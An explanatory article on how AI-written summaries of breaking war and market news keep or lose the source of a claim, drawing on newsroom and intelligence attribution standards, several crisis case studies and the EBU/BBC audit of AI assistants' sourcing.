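# How AI summaries of breaking crisis news keep or lose the source of a claim

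## What does it mean to keep a claim attributed to its source?

Attribution in journalism means stating in a report who a piece of information comes from. In "Forty people died, the health ministry said," the last four words are the attribution. Journalism schools teach the habit early. The textbook chapter *Attribute All Sources* ties it to questions readers would ask anyway about who said something and where the reporters got their data.

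Attribution matters most before anyone has been able to check a claim. In the first hours after a missile strike or a bank failure, few reporters have reached the scene or seen any documents, and most of the news consists of statements by ministries, armies, companies, witnesses and unnamed officials. Some of those statements turn out to be wrong. News agencies attribute the statements they publish so that readers know whose word they are relying on.

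More and more people read crisis news that an AI system has rewritten. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions about current events in their own words, and search engines place AI-written summaries above their results. These rewrites can keep an attribution such as "the ministry said", make it vague, or remove it. Removing it presents the ministry's claim as fact.

### How many people get news this way

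In August 2026, 15% of US adults said they got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots...* (Haner, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center. 65% said they never did, and 1% named chatbots as their preferred news source. Of those who ever use chatbots for news, 57% said they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

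Weekly use of chatbots for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The chapter is part of the Oxford institute's annual Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), which draws on almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets. Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%). About a third of chatbot news users use them for the latest news, a third for summaries, and a third to ask whether a news source is reliable. Growth came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported from the same survey that use was not rising in the UK and the US, which seems to conflict with Pew's American figure. However, the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use, while Pew asked about use "at least sometimes"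 and did its fieldwork in late August, after the Reuters Institute had published.

The chatbot figure is much smaller for breaking news. In Pew Research Center's December 2025 survey, *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, 1% of US adults said they turn to a chatbot first, compared with 36% who go to a preferred news organization, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. Among adults under 30, search engines are the most common first choice, at 41%.

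Search engines are also where most people meet AI-written text. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes and 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes, and Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that they often do so to check whether a story is true. However, Google turns off its AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of news articles instead. When the Reuters Institute compared British searches about the Iran war, queries about the background produced an overview but queries about the latest news did not. The share of Americans who read an AI summary in the first hours of a crisis is therefore below 77% and probably above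 1%, but none of these surveys measured it.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant how many people died in an explosion an hour ago. The assistant's language model learned from text that ends months earlier, so the system has to look up the answer. It turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. Software picks out the passages that best match, often a few paragraphs from each page, and gives them to the model with the question and the operator's standing instructions. The model then writes an answer, a word or part of a word at a time. The system attaches links to particular sentences or lists them underneath.

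In the usual design, no step in this sequence keeps a separate record of who made each claim. The words "the health ministry said" enter the model's input as ordinary text, alongside the number of dead and the name of the town, and the reader sees the attribution only if the model includes it in the summary.

The answer also depends on when the person asks. A *snapshot* is the set of reports that outlets have published by a given moment. The noon snapshot may include one death toll, and the evening snapshot three. The *resolution* of a claim is the later finding that it was true, that it was false, or that the question remains open. Researchers who test an assistant on a past event have to keep later information out of the model's training data and search results. They call any that gets through *leakage*.

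### One sentence, five renderings

In an invented example, a news agency writes, "At least 40 people were killed, the health ministry said; the army said it was investigating." The sentence contains two *claims*, which are statements about the world that can turn out true or false. Each has its own *source*, the person, body or document that makes the claim. The ministry is the source of the death toll, and the army is the source of the statement about an investigation. The agency is the *outlet*, and it vouches only that the ministry and the army said these things. An assistant could pass the sentence on in at least five ways.

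| Rendering | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Full attribution | The health ministry said at least 40 people were killed. The army said it was investigating. |
| Vague attribution | Reports say at least 40 people were killed. |
| Hedge without a source | At least 40 people may have been killed. |
| Bare sentence with a link | At least 40 people were killed. (link to the agency's story) |
| Bare assertion | At least 40 people were killed. |

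With full attribution, the reader gets everything the agency supplied. The reader still doesn't know how the ministry arrived at its number or whether anyone else has checked it, but that information was missing from the original too. The second half is easy to cut for length, but without it the reader no longer learns that the army, which may know a good deal about the strike, has neither accepted nor disputed the toll.

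Readers who see "reports say" know that the claim is someone else's, but not whose it is. In a war, the source may be a health ministry controlled by one of the warring sides, and readers who know that can take it into account. The plural "reports" also suggests that several accounts agree, when twenty outlets may have copied one press release. Those copies are not *confirmation*, which means support from evidence, or from a source, independent of the one that first made the claim.

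A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the expressed certainty of a claim, such as "may" or "appears to". Here it suggests caution without giving a reason. It also changes the claim, because the ministry stated the figure without qualification and the model added the doubt in "may have been killed". The reader can't tell whether "may" expresses too much doubt, because ministry staff counted bodies in a morgue, or too little, because the ministry has a habit of inflating tolls.

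If the sentence includes a link but doesn't name the ministry, readers have to open the page to find out who made the claim. Those who don't click learn only that at least 40 people were killed. Without the link, the summary gives readers no way to trace the claim to the ministry. Shortening the sentence further, to "Forty people were killed", would turn the ministry's minimum into a total.

The hedged sentence, the linked sentence and the bare one are all *assertions*, claims in the summary's own voice with no source in the wording. *Attribution loss* occurs when the original text attributes a claim and the summary asserts it. "Reports say" is a borderline case, and anyone counting losses has to decide beforehand how to classify it. *Certainty inflation* is a separate fault, in which a rewrite expresses more certainty than the text it came from. The two often occur together, as in the bare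 assertion, but either can occur alone. "At least 40 people may have been killed" loses the source without adding certainty, while "the ministry confirmed that at least 40 people were killed" adds certainty even though it keeps the source.

### Why "S said P" can be true when P is false

"The ministry said at least 40 people were killed" is a claim about what the ministry said, and a recording of its briefing would settle it. "At least 40 people were killed" is a claim about deaths, and settling it takes hospital and morgue records. Neither claim implies the other. If investigators later establish that 12 people died, the agency's attributed sentence is still true, because the ministry did say 40. The agency will update its story but won't need to correct that sentence. The assistant's unattributed version was false from the moment it was produced, even though nobody could have shown it then.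 An assistant can also misreport the source. If it writes "the ministry said 40" when the ministry said 14, the attribution is false whatever the true toll.

The verb used to report a claim can signal whether the claim is true. "Said" leaves that open, but "revealed" implies the claim is true, since nobody can reveal that 40 people died unless 40 people died. Linguists call such verbs factive. "Confirmed" works in much the same way in news prose. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the news agency's rules for its own journalists, advises against "refute", which means to disprove, and warns that "insists" can suggest the writer has taken a side. A model that replaces "said" with a livelier verb can therefore keep the source and still distort the sentence's meaning.

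A ministry's statement is some evidence that what it says is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the ministry makes such statements when they are false, which readers cannot judge unless they know the ministry is the source. A sentence can attribute an unconfirmed claim perfectly without estimating the probability that it is true. Making that estimate is a matter of *calibration*, the match between expressed confidence and how often claims made with that confidence prove true.

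### Why a link does not do the same work

A *citation* is a link or footnote to a page, and that page may quote the ministry, the army, two witnesses and a foreign government. A footnote after "at least 40 people were killed" looks like proof of the deaths, but the page shows only that the ministry announced them. Outlets also update their stories through the day, so a reader who clicks in the evening may find a different number from the one the assistant retrieved.

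Many readers of AI answers do not click through to the original news. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from an AI chatbot. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so that is a little under half of the users. Those who do click are more likely than users of search or social media to say that they want to verify the news or find out more about its source. Some of them are presumably looking for information that the answer could have included in a clause.

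A long list of links can make it harder to find the source of a claim. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organized an audit of more than 3,000 AI answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and issued a companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). In one case from the guide, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the AI search service Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Perplexity listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in the body of its answer.

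News agencies faced a version of this question before chatbots existed. *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources* describes older rules at the Associated Press (AP) that required stories to credit other organizations' information in the body of the text; a link at the end was not enough. The editor Michael Oreskes also gave staff a practical reason: if another organization's material proved wrong, AP would name that organization in the correction.

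### What newsrooms require

Under AP's current rule, its journalists must attribute any disputable fact that AP did not witness, gather or confirm itself. The attribution goes just before or after the information, in the same sentence, and writers repeat it in later paragraphs unless the context makes the source perfectly clear. Of the five renderings above, only full attribution meets this rule. "Reports say" fails because it doesn't identify the source, and a link fails because it is outside the sentence.

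Under the rule, AP can state a toll in its own voice once its own reporters have confirmed it. An AI assistant has no reporters at the scene and doesn't call hospitals, so a strict reading would require it to attribute nearly every disputable fact about a recent attack. Agreement among several outlets could arguably count as confirmation, but only if the outlets did separate reporting, and the passages in the model's input may not show whether they did.

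Reuters gives much the same instruction for different reasons. It says attribution lets customers and the public assess how reliable the material is. It prefers named sources because they take responsibility for what they say, although Reuters remains liable for accuracy. Its journalists should cross-check wherever possible, talk to all sides of a conflict and be explicit about what they do not know. They must never cite sources in the plural when they have only one, which rules out the most common use of "reports say". Reuters states the standard most plainly in its section on bias: "Allegations should not be portrayed as fact."

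AP and Reuters both allow anonymous sources under certain conditions. At AP, the material must be information rather than opinion or speculation, it must be vital to the report and unavailable any other way, and the source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager must approve, and AP routinely seeks more than one independent source. The story should describe the source as specifically as possible and, where relevant, give the motive for talking. Reuters will run a story from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases, when a trusted source with direct knowledge supplies credible information, and such stories require special authorization. A summary that shortens "a senior official directly involved in the discussions" to "officials" removes the description these rules are meant to secure.

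Reuters aims to report facts, not rumours, but it makes an exception when a rumour moves a market. Its journalists then have a duty to tell readers why prices are moving and to try to verify the rumour or disprove it. If the market is moving fast and violently enough, Reuters may publish before they have done either. Such a story is accurate because it says that traders are acting on a rumour. A summary that repeats the claim without calling it a rumour reports as fact an event that may never have happened.

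An assistant is most like a newsroom relaying another newsroom's story. RTDNA, an American association of broadcast journalists, tells newsrooms in its guidance *Using Confidential Sources* that in this case they should credit the outlet and describe its anonymous sources as clearly as possible. "According to Reuters, 40 people were killed" credits the outlet but doesn't describe its source, which gives the impression that Reuters counted the dead itself.

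The EBU toolkit, written with the BBC, applies newsroom standards to AI answers. A good answer conveys the level of certainty that a statement warrants, attributes opinions clearly and accurately, and supplies sources for key claims. It needs both accurate attribution in the text and a link to an appropriate source. In one of the toolkit's examples, Microsoft's Copilot was asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs and stated the White House's explanation as fact, without attribution, though several economists had refuted it, according to the evaluator from Radio-Canada. In another, Copilot credited an analysis of climate change and forest fires to the outlet, the German broadcaster ZDF, instead of its source, Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

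The toolkit puts both cases under the heading of opinion and fact, but a death toll reported by a ministry fits neither label well because it is a factual claim that nobody has yet confirmed. An evaluator who looks only for unmarked opinions could see nothing wrong with "at least 40 people were killed."

### What intelligence analysts require

American intelligence agencies have more precise terms for this because their readers act on reports they cannot check. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies. It sets nine standards of tradecraft and treats the quality of a source separately from the likelihood of a judgment.

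Analysts must identify the sources behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality and credibility: the sources' access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deliberate deception. They must also express likelihood in words from a fixed scale.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
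| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence, a third quantity, is how firm the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is, given the amount and quality of the source material, the logic and the analyst's grasp of the subject. An analyst can be highly confident that an event is unlikely. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University noted that questions from senior readers showed confusion when assessments combined the two.

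A summary of the invented strike that met this standard might read: "The health ministry, which runs the hospitals and belongs to one side in the war, reported at least 40 dead. The toll is likely in the dozens. Confidence is low because this judgment rests on one source." If an assistant writes only "at least 40 people were likely killed," the reader gets a probability but cannot see what it is based on.

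ICD 203 comes closest to the newsroom idea of attribution where it requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. By that standard, the hedged version is a worse failure than it looks, because readers will naturally attribute the caution in "may have been killed" to the ministry, which expressed none.

Analysts must also say how a judgment agrees with or differs from earlier ones, and ODNI specifically says that recurrent products "such as daily crisis reports" should note any change. If the ministry cut its toll from 40 to 12 overnight, the morning report would have to point out the drop. A chatbot usually writes each answer from scratch, without an earlier one to compare it with. Someone who asks in the evening and again the next morning may get two different tolls, both stated confidently, with no sign that one has replaced the other.

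## How do early reports of wars and market shocks turn out wrong?

Attributing a claim with a phrase such as "the ministry said" helps readers with only some of the ways early crisis reports fail. A source may make a false claim that hundreds of outlets repeat, or somebody may attribute an invented statement to a trusted source. An early report may also be right while officials deny it. Four episodes from recent wars and two from financial markets cover these cases. Most are famous because the first reports were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often early reports fail. Times without a zone are US Eastern.

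### One official, repeated by many outlets

On 15 November 2022 Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine's energy infrastructure. That afternoon an explosion killed two men at a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a deliberate Russian attack could have drawn the alliance into the war.

Shortly before 2 p.m. in Washington, AP sent out an alert saying that Russian missiles had "crossed into NATO member Poland, killing two people," citing "a senior U.S. intelligence official." AP noted that the Polish government had not confirmed this, according to *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a Washington Post reconstruction published by The Spokesman-Review. Thousands of outlets received the alert, and the wording changed as they passed the news on. Reuters' *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing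 Two* (2022) was the most careful version. Ukrainska Pravda's *US intel confirms Russian missiles entered Polish territory* (2022) went online at 9:03 p.m. in Kyiv (2:03 p.m. in Washington), minutes after the alert. The Post collected the other three examples below.

| Outlet | Wording | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | A US official said so, AP reported; Reuters "could not immediately confirm the information" | The official and AP |
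| Ukrainska Pravda | "US intel confirms" (headline) | US intelligence as a whole |
| Fox News, on air | A "Russian missile" struck Poland | A "senior U.S. official" and "reports on the ground" |
| CNN, online | Poland "confirms a Russian-made missile" caused the blasts | Poland |
| CBS, on Twitter | "Two Russian missiles crossed over the Ukrainian border into Poland" | None |

Ukrainska Pravda's headline changed one anonymous official to "US intel" and "says" to "confirms". The article's opening sentence cited plural "sources", although a line underneath correctly credited AP and a single unnamed official. CNN attributed its claim to a source, and the claim was true, but it didn't mention that Ukraine also uses Russian-made missiles. The correspondent in CBS's television report stressed that the missiles could be either side's, but the tweet promoting the report left that out.

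A reader who saw all five could easily have counted five confirmations of a Russian attack, but the claim that Russia had fired the missiles rested mainly on one official's word. Government Executive's *Deadly 'Projectile' in Poland Raises Tensions As Russian Strikes Pound Ukraine* (2022) quoted a version in which AP also cited "another person", but AP's later correction mentions only the official. The article also reported that Russia denied involvement and that a Pentagon spokesman could neither corroborate nor refute the reports. Some analysts had doubts even before the alert. According to a critical commentary in Responsible Statecraft (2022), they thought the debris in early photographs resembled an S-300, a Soviet-era air-defence missile that Ukraine still fires.

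Shortly after midnight, AP warned newsrooms that three US officials, also anonymous, had contradicted its original source. In the version of AP's story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), they said preliminary assessments indicated that Ukrainian forces had fired the missile at an incoming Russian one. President Joe Biden called a Russian attack "unlikely", and NATO's secretary general ruled one out several hours later. On Wednesday afternoon, AP replaced the original online story with a correction.

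Fox News, drawing on internal messages published by the news site Semafor, reported that the mistaken alert went out less than ten minutes after the reporter first told colleagues about the tip. An editor approved the alert because she believed a senior colleague had vetted the source. He had approved the same source in the past, but he didn't know about this tip. AP required a manager to approve anonymous sources, and the staff thought they had followed that rule.

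AP's alert may have accurately reported a false claim, since AP's *Correction* (2022) still attributes the information to the official. AP nevertheless wrote that it had "reported erroneously". Readers did not know the official's name and could not ask how the official knew. They were relying on AP's choice of source, and AP took responsibility for it. AP fired the reporter the following Monday.

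Polish investigators concluded in September 2023 that Ukraine had launched two S-300 missiles, and that one hit its target while the other flew into Poland after its self-destruct mechanism failed, The Kyiv Independent reported, citing the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*. Poland's justice minister complained that Ukraine had not cooperated. The Ukrainian outlet Babel described the finding more cautiously, as "probably Ukrainian", and reported that Poland later suspended the investigation.

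### A trusted name on a false claim

AP did publish the report in Przewodów's case, but on 23 April 2013 hackers took over its Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) gives the time of the tweet as 1:07 p.m. The account had nearly two million followers, and Bloomberg's trading terminals, which had begun to show tweets that year, displayed the message to traders.

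After hackers sent a bogus message from the Associated Press Twitter account, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell from 14,697.15 at 1:08 to 14,548.58 at 1:10 and had rebounded by 1:13, according to Silverstein (2013), in *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*. Reuters, in *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, reported a slightly smaller drop of 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and calculated that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. Some traders blamed automated trading. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and the White House press secretary said the president was fine. Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes and 4,000 retweets. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

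Following the usual advice to name the source would have made a summary of the hoax AP tweet worse. "AP reports two explosions at the White House" contains two falsehoods, because there were no explosions and AP had not reported any. AP's name also made the message believable. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out that the false report never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so subscribers could have found a reason for doubt by checking there, but readers who saw only the tweet could not.

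The tariff rumour of 7 April 2025 had a similar structure, with a White House adviser in AP's place. Five days earlier President Donald Trump had announced sweeping tariffs, and share prices had been falling since. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett began with "Yeah, you know" and went on to say that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide." He added that more than 50 countries were negotiating. The exchange appears in Czopek (2025), *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, which supplies most of this timeline:

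| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small account on X, posts: "Hassett: Trump is considering a 90-day pause in tariffs", with China excepted. |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, posts the same headline. |
| 10:14 | The market site ForexLive warns that the source is unclear. At about the same time a CNBC anchor says, "Apparently, Hassett's been saying" it. An on-screen banner follows. |
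| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the headline, citing CNBC. |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, calls the story "fake news". |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it too. |

A false report of a pause in tariffs lifted the stock market by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to the Dow Jones figures in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The S&P 500 had opened down 4.7% and swung to a gain of 3.4%. By 10:41 it had lost $2.5 trillion again, and it closed down 0.2%, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The Dow erased a 1,700-point loss, rose by more than 800 points and fell back to a loss of 629, according to AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025).

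Nobody has established where the headline began. The Washington Examiner (2025) suggested that Hassett's "yeah" merely acknowledged the question, but a careless listener might have taken it for an answer. NPR and AP both left that word out when they quoted Hassett, so their readers could not see this possible source of the mistake. Mishearing doesn't explain why the headline exempted China, because nothing in the published answer did.

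After 10:11, the people spreading the claim used one another as evidence. Whoever runs the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that they judged the headline credible "given the market movement". CNBC's anchors cited the headline to explain the same movement, and Reuters took it from CNBC. When NBC News asked for a source, the person behind Hammer Capital pointed to CNBC and to the Reuters headline, which had appeared nine minutes after Hammer Capital's own post. That person also said trading desks had been circulating the claim since 10:09. A screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note later appeared, but the bank found no evidence that it was authentic.

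Reuters withdrew its story that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause. Its rules on rumours would have allowed it to report instead that shares were rising on an unverified report about Hassett. ForexLive had published roughly that six minutes earlier. After the first mentions, CNBC's reporters also repeatedly told viewers that the White House had not confirmed the news.

On 9 April, two days after the White House called the idea fake news, Trump announced a 90-day pause on most of the country-by-country tariffs, except those on China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. *Flip flop* (Sherman, 2025), another PolitiFact check, compares the announcement with the earlier denials. Leavitt had said on 8 April that Trump was not considering a delay, but on 9 April Trump said that he had been thinking about one "over the last few days".

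The false headline therefore made two claims, that Trump was considering a pause and that Hassett had said so. The recording shows that Hassett didn't say it. Whether Trump was considering a pause on the morning of 7 April is unclear, because his account and Leavitt's are hard to reconcile. Anyone who marked the headline true because a pause followed would be checking a different claim from the one that moved the market. A summary that kept "Hassett said" would have repeated the claim that the recording disproves, while one that dropped his name would have stated as fact something the White House was denying.

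### An interested party as the only source

On 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion hit the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. At 1:36 p.m. the *New York Times* reported on its live blog that an Israeli strike had killed at least 200 people, citing a spokeswoman for Gaza's health ministry. Three minutes later it added that the Israeli military was checking. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) used archived copies of the homepage to reconstruct what readers saw next.

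| Time of copy | Main headline | Elsewhere at the top of the page |
|---|---|---|
| 2:09 | Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say | At least 200 dead, according to the ministry |
| 2:25 | Unchanged, but now across the full width of the page | "At Least 500 Dead in Gaza Attack", with no source in that line |
| 3:44 | Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say | Israel "Urges Caution as It Investigates" |
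| 4:01 | At Least 500 Dead in Strike on Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say | Israelis blame a misfired Palestinian rocket |
| 4:28 | Hundreds Dead in Blast at Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say | Each side blames the other, with its account spelled out |

The paper may have made other changes between the archived copies, but the table still shows how much a headline can change while keeping the word "say". "Palestinian officials" became "Palestinians", which could mean anybody in Gaza, including survivors. "Strike" changed to "blast" only at 4:28, nearly half an hour after the page began to carry Israel's account of a misfired rocket. Until then, a bullet point referred to "the deadly strike on the hospital" without citing a source.

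On 23 October the *Times* published an editors' note. The editors said the first accounts had attributed the claim of Israeli responsibility, but conceded that the coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. They wrote that readers had been given the wrong impression of what was known and how credible the account was. The main headline met AP's rule on attribution because it named a source in the same sentence. The editors objected to its prominence and to the missing words "could not be verified". Readers could tell from the attribution that somebody was making the claim, but not that the source belonged to one side of the war or that no one else had yet been able to check it.

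By the date of the note, American and other officials had said that their evidence pointed to a rocket from Palestinian fighters' positions. Israel blamed Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, and Islamic Jihad denied responsibility. Nieman Lab judged that independent analysts generally favoured the misfired-rocket explanation, although much remained unknown. UnHerd (2023) reported that US and French intelligence largely agreed, but it wrote of a "Hamas rocket", whereas Israel had blamed Islamic Jihad. The health ministry later put the death toll at 471, below the "at least 500" of the first afternoon, and the *Times* told readers that the true number might be lower.

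Al-Ahli does not show that a warring government's account of a strike on civilians is probably false. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian outlets began to report the attack that afternoon, with a toll of five that they expected to rise. Several days later, EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, a guide to false claims about the war, still described the origin of the attack as unknown. Fact-checkers can also lose the source of a claim. The guide attributed a report of three airstrikes to the town's mayor, but stated without attribution that the attack had killed at least 168 people.

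Some social media users claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had taken responsibility for the school strike. The Belgian broadcaster VRT found that no official source had said so, so this attribution was invented, like the one to Hassett. On 3 March a journalist asked Leavitt whether a US strike had hit the school and killed 175 people. "Not that we know of," she replied, adding that an investigation was under way. *Disinformation and War Propaganda in the Iran-Israel-US War* (2026), a compilation of press reports, pairs her answer with a PBS report in which a US official briefed on an initial review called the strike "likely American". Iran released what it described as missile debris to support the same conclusion.

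Independent investigations later concluded that a US strike had hit the school. People involved in the US military's own investigation, which had not finished, corroborated this and said the military had known within hours. Iran was right on the main point, but the tolls circulating a few days after the strike, such as 168 and 175, were higher than the 156 dead found in later counts. Although the American answer of 3 March was attributed, official and on the record, it left the public further from the truth than Iran's account did.

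### An early claim that proved true

The same morning's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but for most of a day nobody outside a few governments could be sure of it. Israel's Channel 12 first reported the death, and other Israeli outlets repeated the report, citing Channel 12, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Iran's supreme leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei killed in Israeli airstrikes?* (2026). The Przewodów error also spread as outlets repeated another outlet's report.

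Timestamps on news pages give only a rough order of events, because they show when an outlet last updated a page and each statement may be older. Times here are in UTC, three and a half hours behind Tehran. By 15:20 on 28 February, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had told NBC News that Khamenei was alive "as far as I know". Later that day, Reuters' *Iran's Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei killed, senior Israeli official says* (2026) reported the death with its source in the headline. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of "many signs that this tyrant is no longer", and some hours later Trump wrote that Khamenei was dead. At 00:42 on 1 March, Republic World's *Iranian Media Rejects Reports Of Khamenei's Death* (2026) still reported that two Iranian news agencies, Tasnim and Mehr, were quoting a source close to Khamenei's office who insisted he was "steadfast and firmly commanding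 the field." By 02:08, Iranian state media had announced his death, according to Dawn's *Khamenei killed in early hours of Saturday* (2026).

Outlets generally kept the attribution but made several statements sound more certain. The headline of Dawn's *Khamenei is alive, Iran interested in de-escalation* (2026) omits Araghchi's qualifier "as far as I know", though the article quotes it. Netanyahu had spoken only of signs, but the summary at the top of DW's live blog, *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead, state media confirms* (2026), said he "announced" the killing. Fortune (2026) wrote that Israeli officials, and then Trump, "confirmed" the death, although both governments were fighting Iran and neither was independent of the strike. This certainty inflation affected both the true claim that Khamenei was dead and the false denial.

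Anyone who asked at 16:00 whether Khamenei was dead should have been told that Israeli media said so and that Iran's foreign minister believed otherwise. The claim that he was dead turned out to be true, but the public evidence at that hour didn't justify stating it as fact. Early reports the same day said that a strike had also killed the former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. Later reporting refuted them, so Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars, now lists him as injured. Iranian state television wasn't reliable about every death in Khamenei's family either. On 2 March it announced that his wife had died of her injuries, and ten days later the Iranian agency Fars reported that she was alive.

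### Why the speaker's interests matter

The statements that held up best in the war episodes came from people with a reason to say the opposite. Iranian state media had carried denials for hours before announcing Khamenei's death. The US official who called the Minab strike "likely American" was blaming the official's own side, and the officials who attributed the Przewodów missile to Ukraine were blaming a country that the United States was arming. Three cases can't establish a rule, and two of them involve anonymous officials whose motives nobody outside can check. But they do show why a reader needs to know who is speaking. An Israeli official and Iranian television both said Khamenei was dead, and the Iranian report was far stronger evidence, but a reader can't tell the two reports apart without the source.

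A source's motive alone is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, since the Israeli official had an obvious motive and was right. The source's access to the facts also matters. Israel had carried out the strike, and its officials told Reuters that Khamenei's body had been recovered, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei killed amid Israel-US strikes* (2026). Iran could also have disproved the claim, had it been false, by putting Khamenei on television.

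Access also helps explain why the market rumours were corrected much faster than the wartime ones. AP could say within minutes that it had lost control of its account, and the White House could speak for Hassett in about twenty minutes. In Przewodów, investigators had to examine the debris, and prosecutors took ten months. Even so, the 2013 tweet hurt investors within three minutes and the tariff headline within ten, before either denial had reached most of the people trading.

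### What the corrections left behind

Corrections don't reach every page that repeated the original report. Ukrainska Pravda's article still has the headline "US intel confirms", although AP withdrew the report it was based on. Common Dreams (2022) added AP's correction to its story on 22 November, six days after AP issued it. Pompilio and Wittes (2023) argued in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected* that governments and international bodies did far worse than the *Times* after the Al-Ahli hospital explosion, because they did not correct their early statements.

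Other outlets overwrite their early reports. The Kyiv Independent's page on Khamenei now reports his death as fact. Its earlier headline, which said that Israel claimed he was dead and Tehran denied it, survives only in the page's web address. A search a week after a crisis can therefore return both an uncorrected error from the first hour and a page that no longer shows the claim was ever in doubt.

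## How often do AI assistants lose or confuse the source of a claim?

No large study has counted how often AI assistants drop attribution from crisis news. The closest measurement is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit that the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists rated AI answers to news questions and found that 31% had significant problems with sourcing and 6% had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact. Neither figure measures how often attribution is lost, because the first mostly concerns links and the second leaves out most factual claims, such as a ministry's death toll.

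### How the audit worked

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. The organizers took 30 "core" questions from searches audiences had made, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Who is the Pope?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each broadcaster began every prompt with an instruction to use its own reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks while they collected answers.

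The raters were 271 journalists from the same broadcasters, who did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to local questions that some broadcasters had added. The main percentages cover only the core answers. For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by what was known on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments did not count against the assistant.

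Project teams then checked that the evidence supported every significant issue. The published method doesn't describe a similar check on answers that passed, so the process was probably better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the raters missed.

### What each percentage counts

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Including minor issues raises that to 81%.

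| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | | 45% | 26–67% |
| Sourcing | Whether the cited pages support the answer's claims, and whether it has links to specific pages at all | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotes are right | 20% | 8–40% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% | 4–24% |
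| Opinion and fact | Whether it is clear what is someone's opinion and what is fact | 6% | 1–17% |
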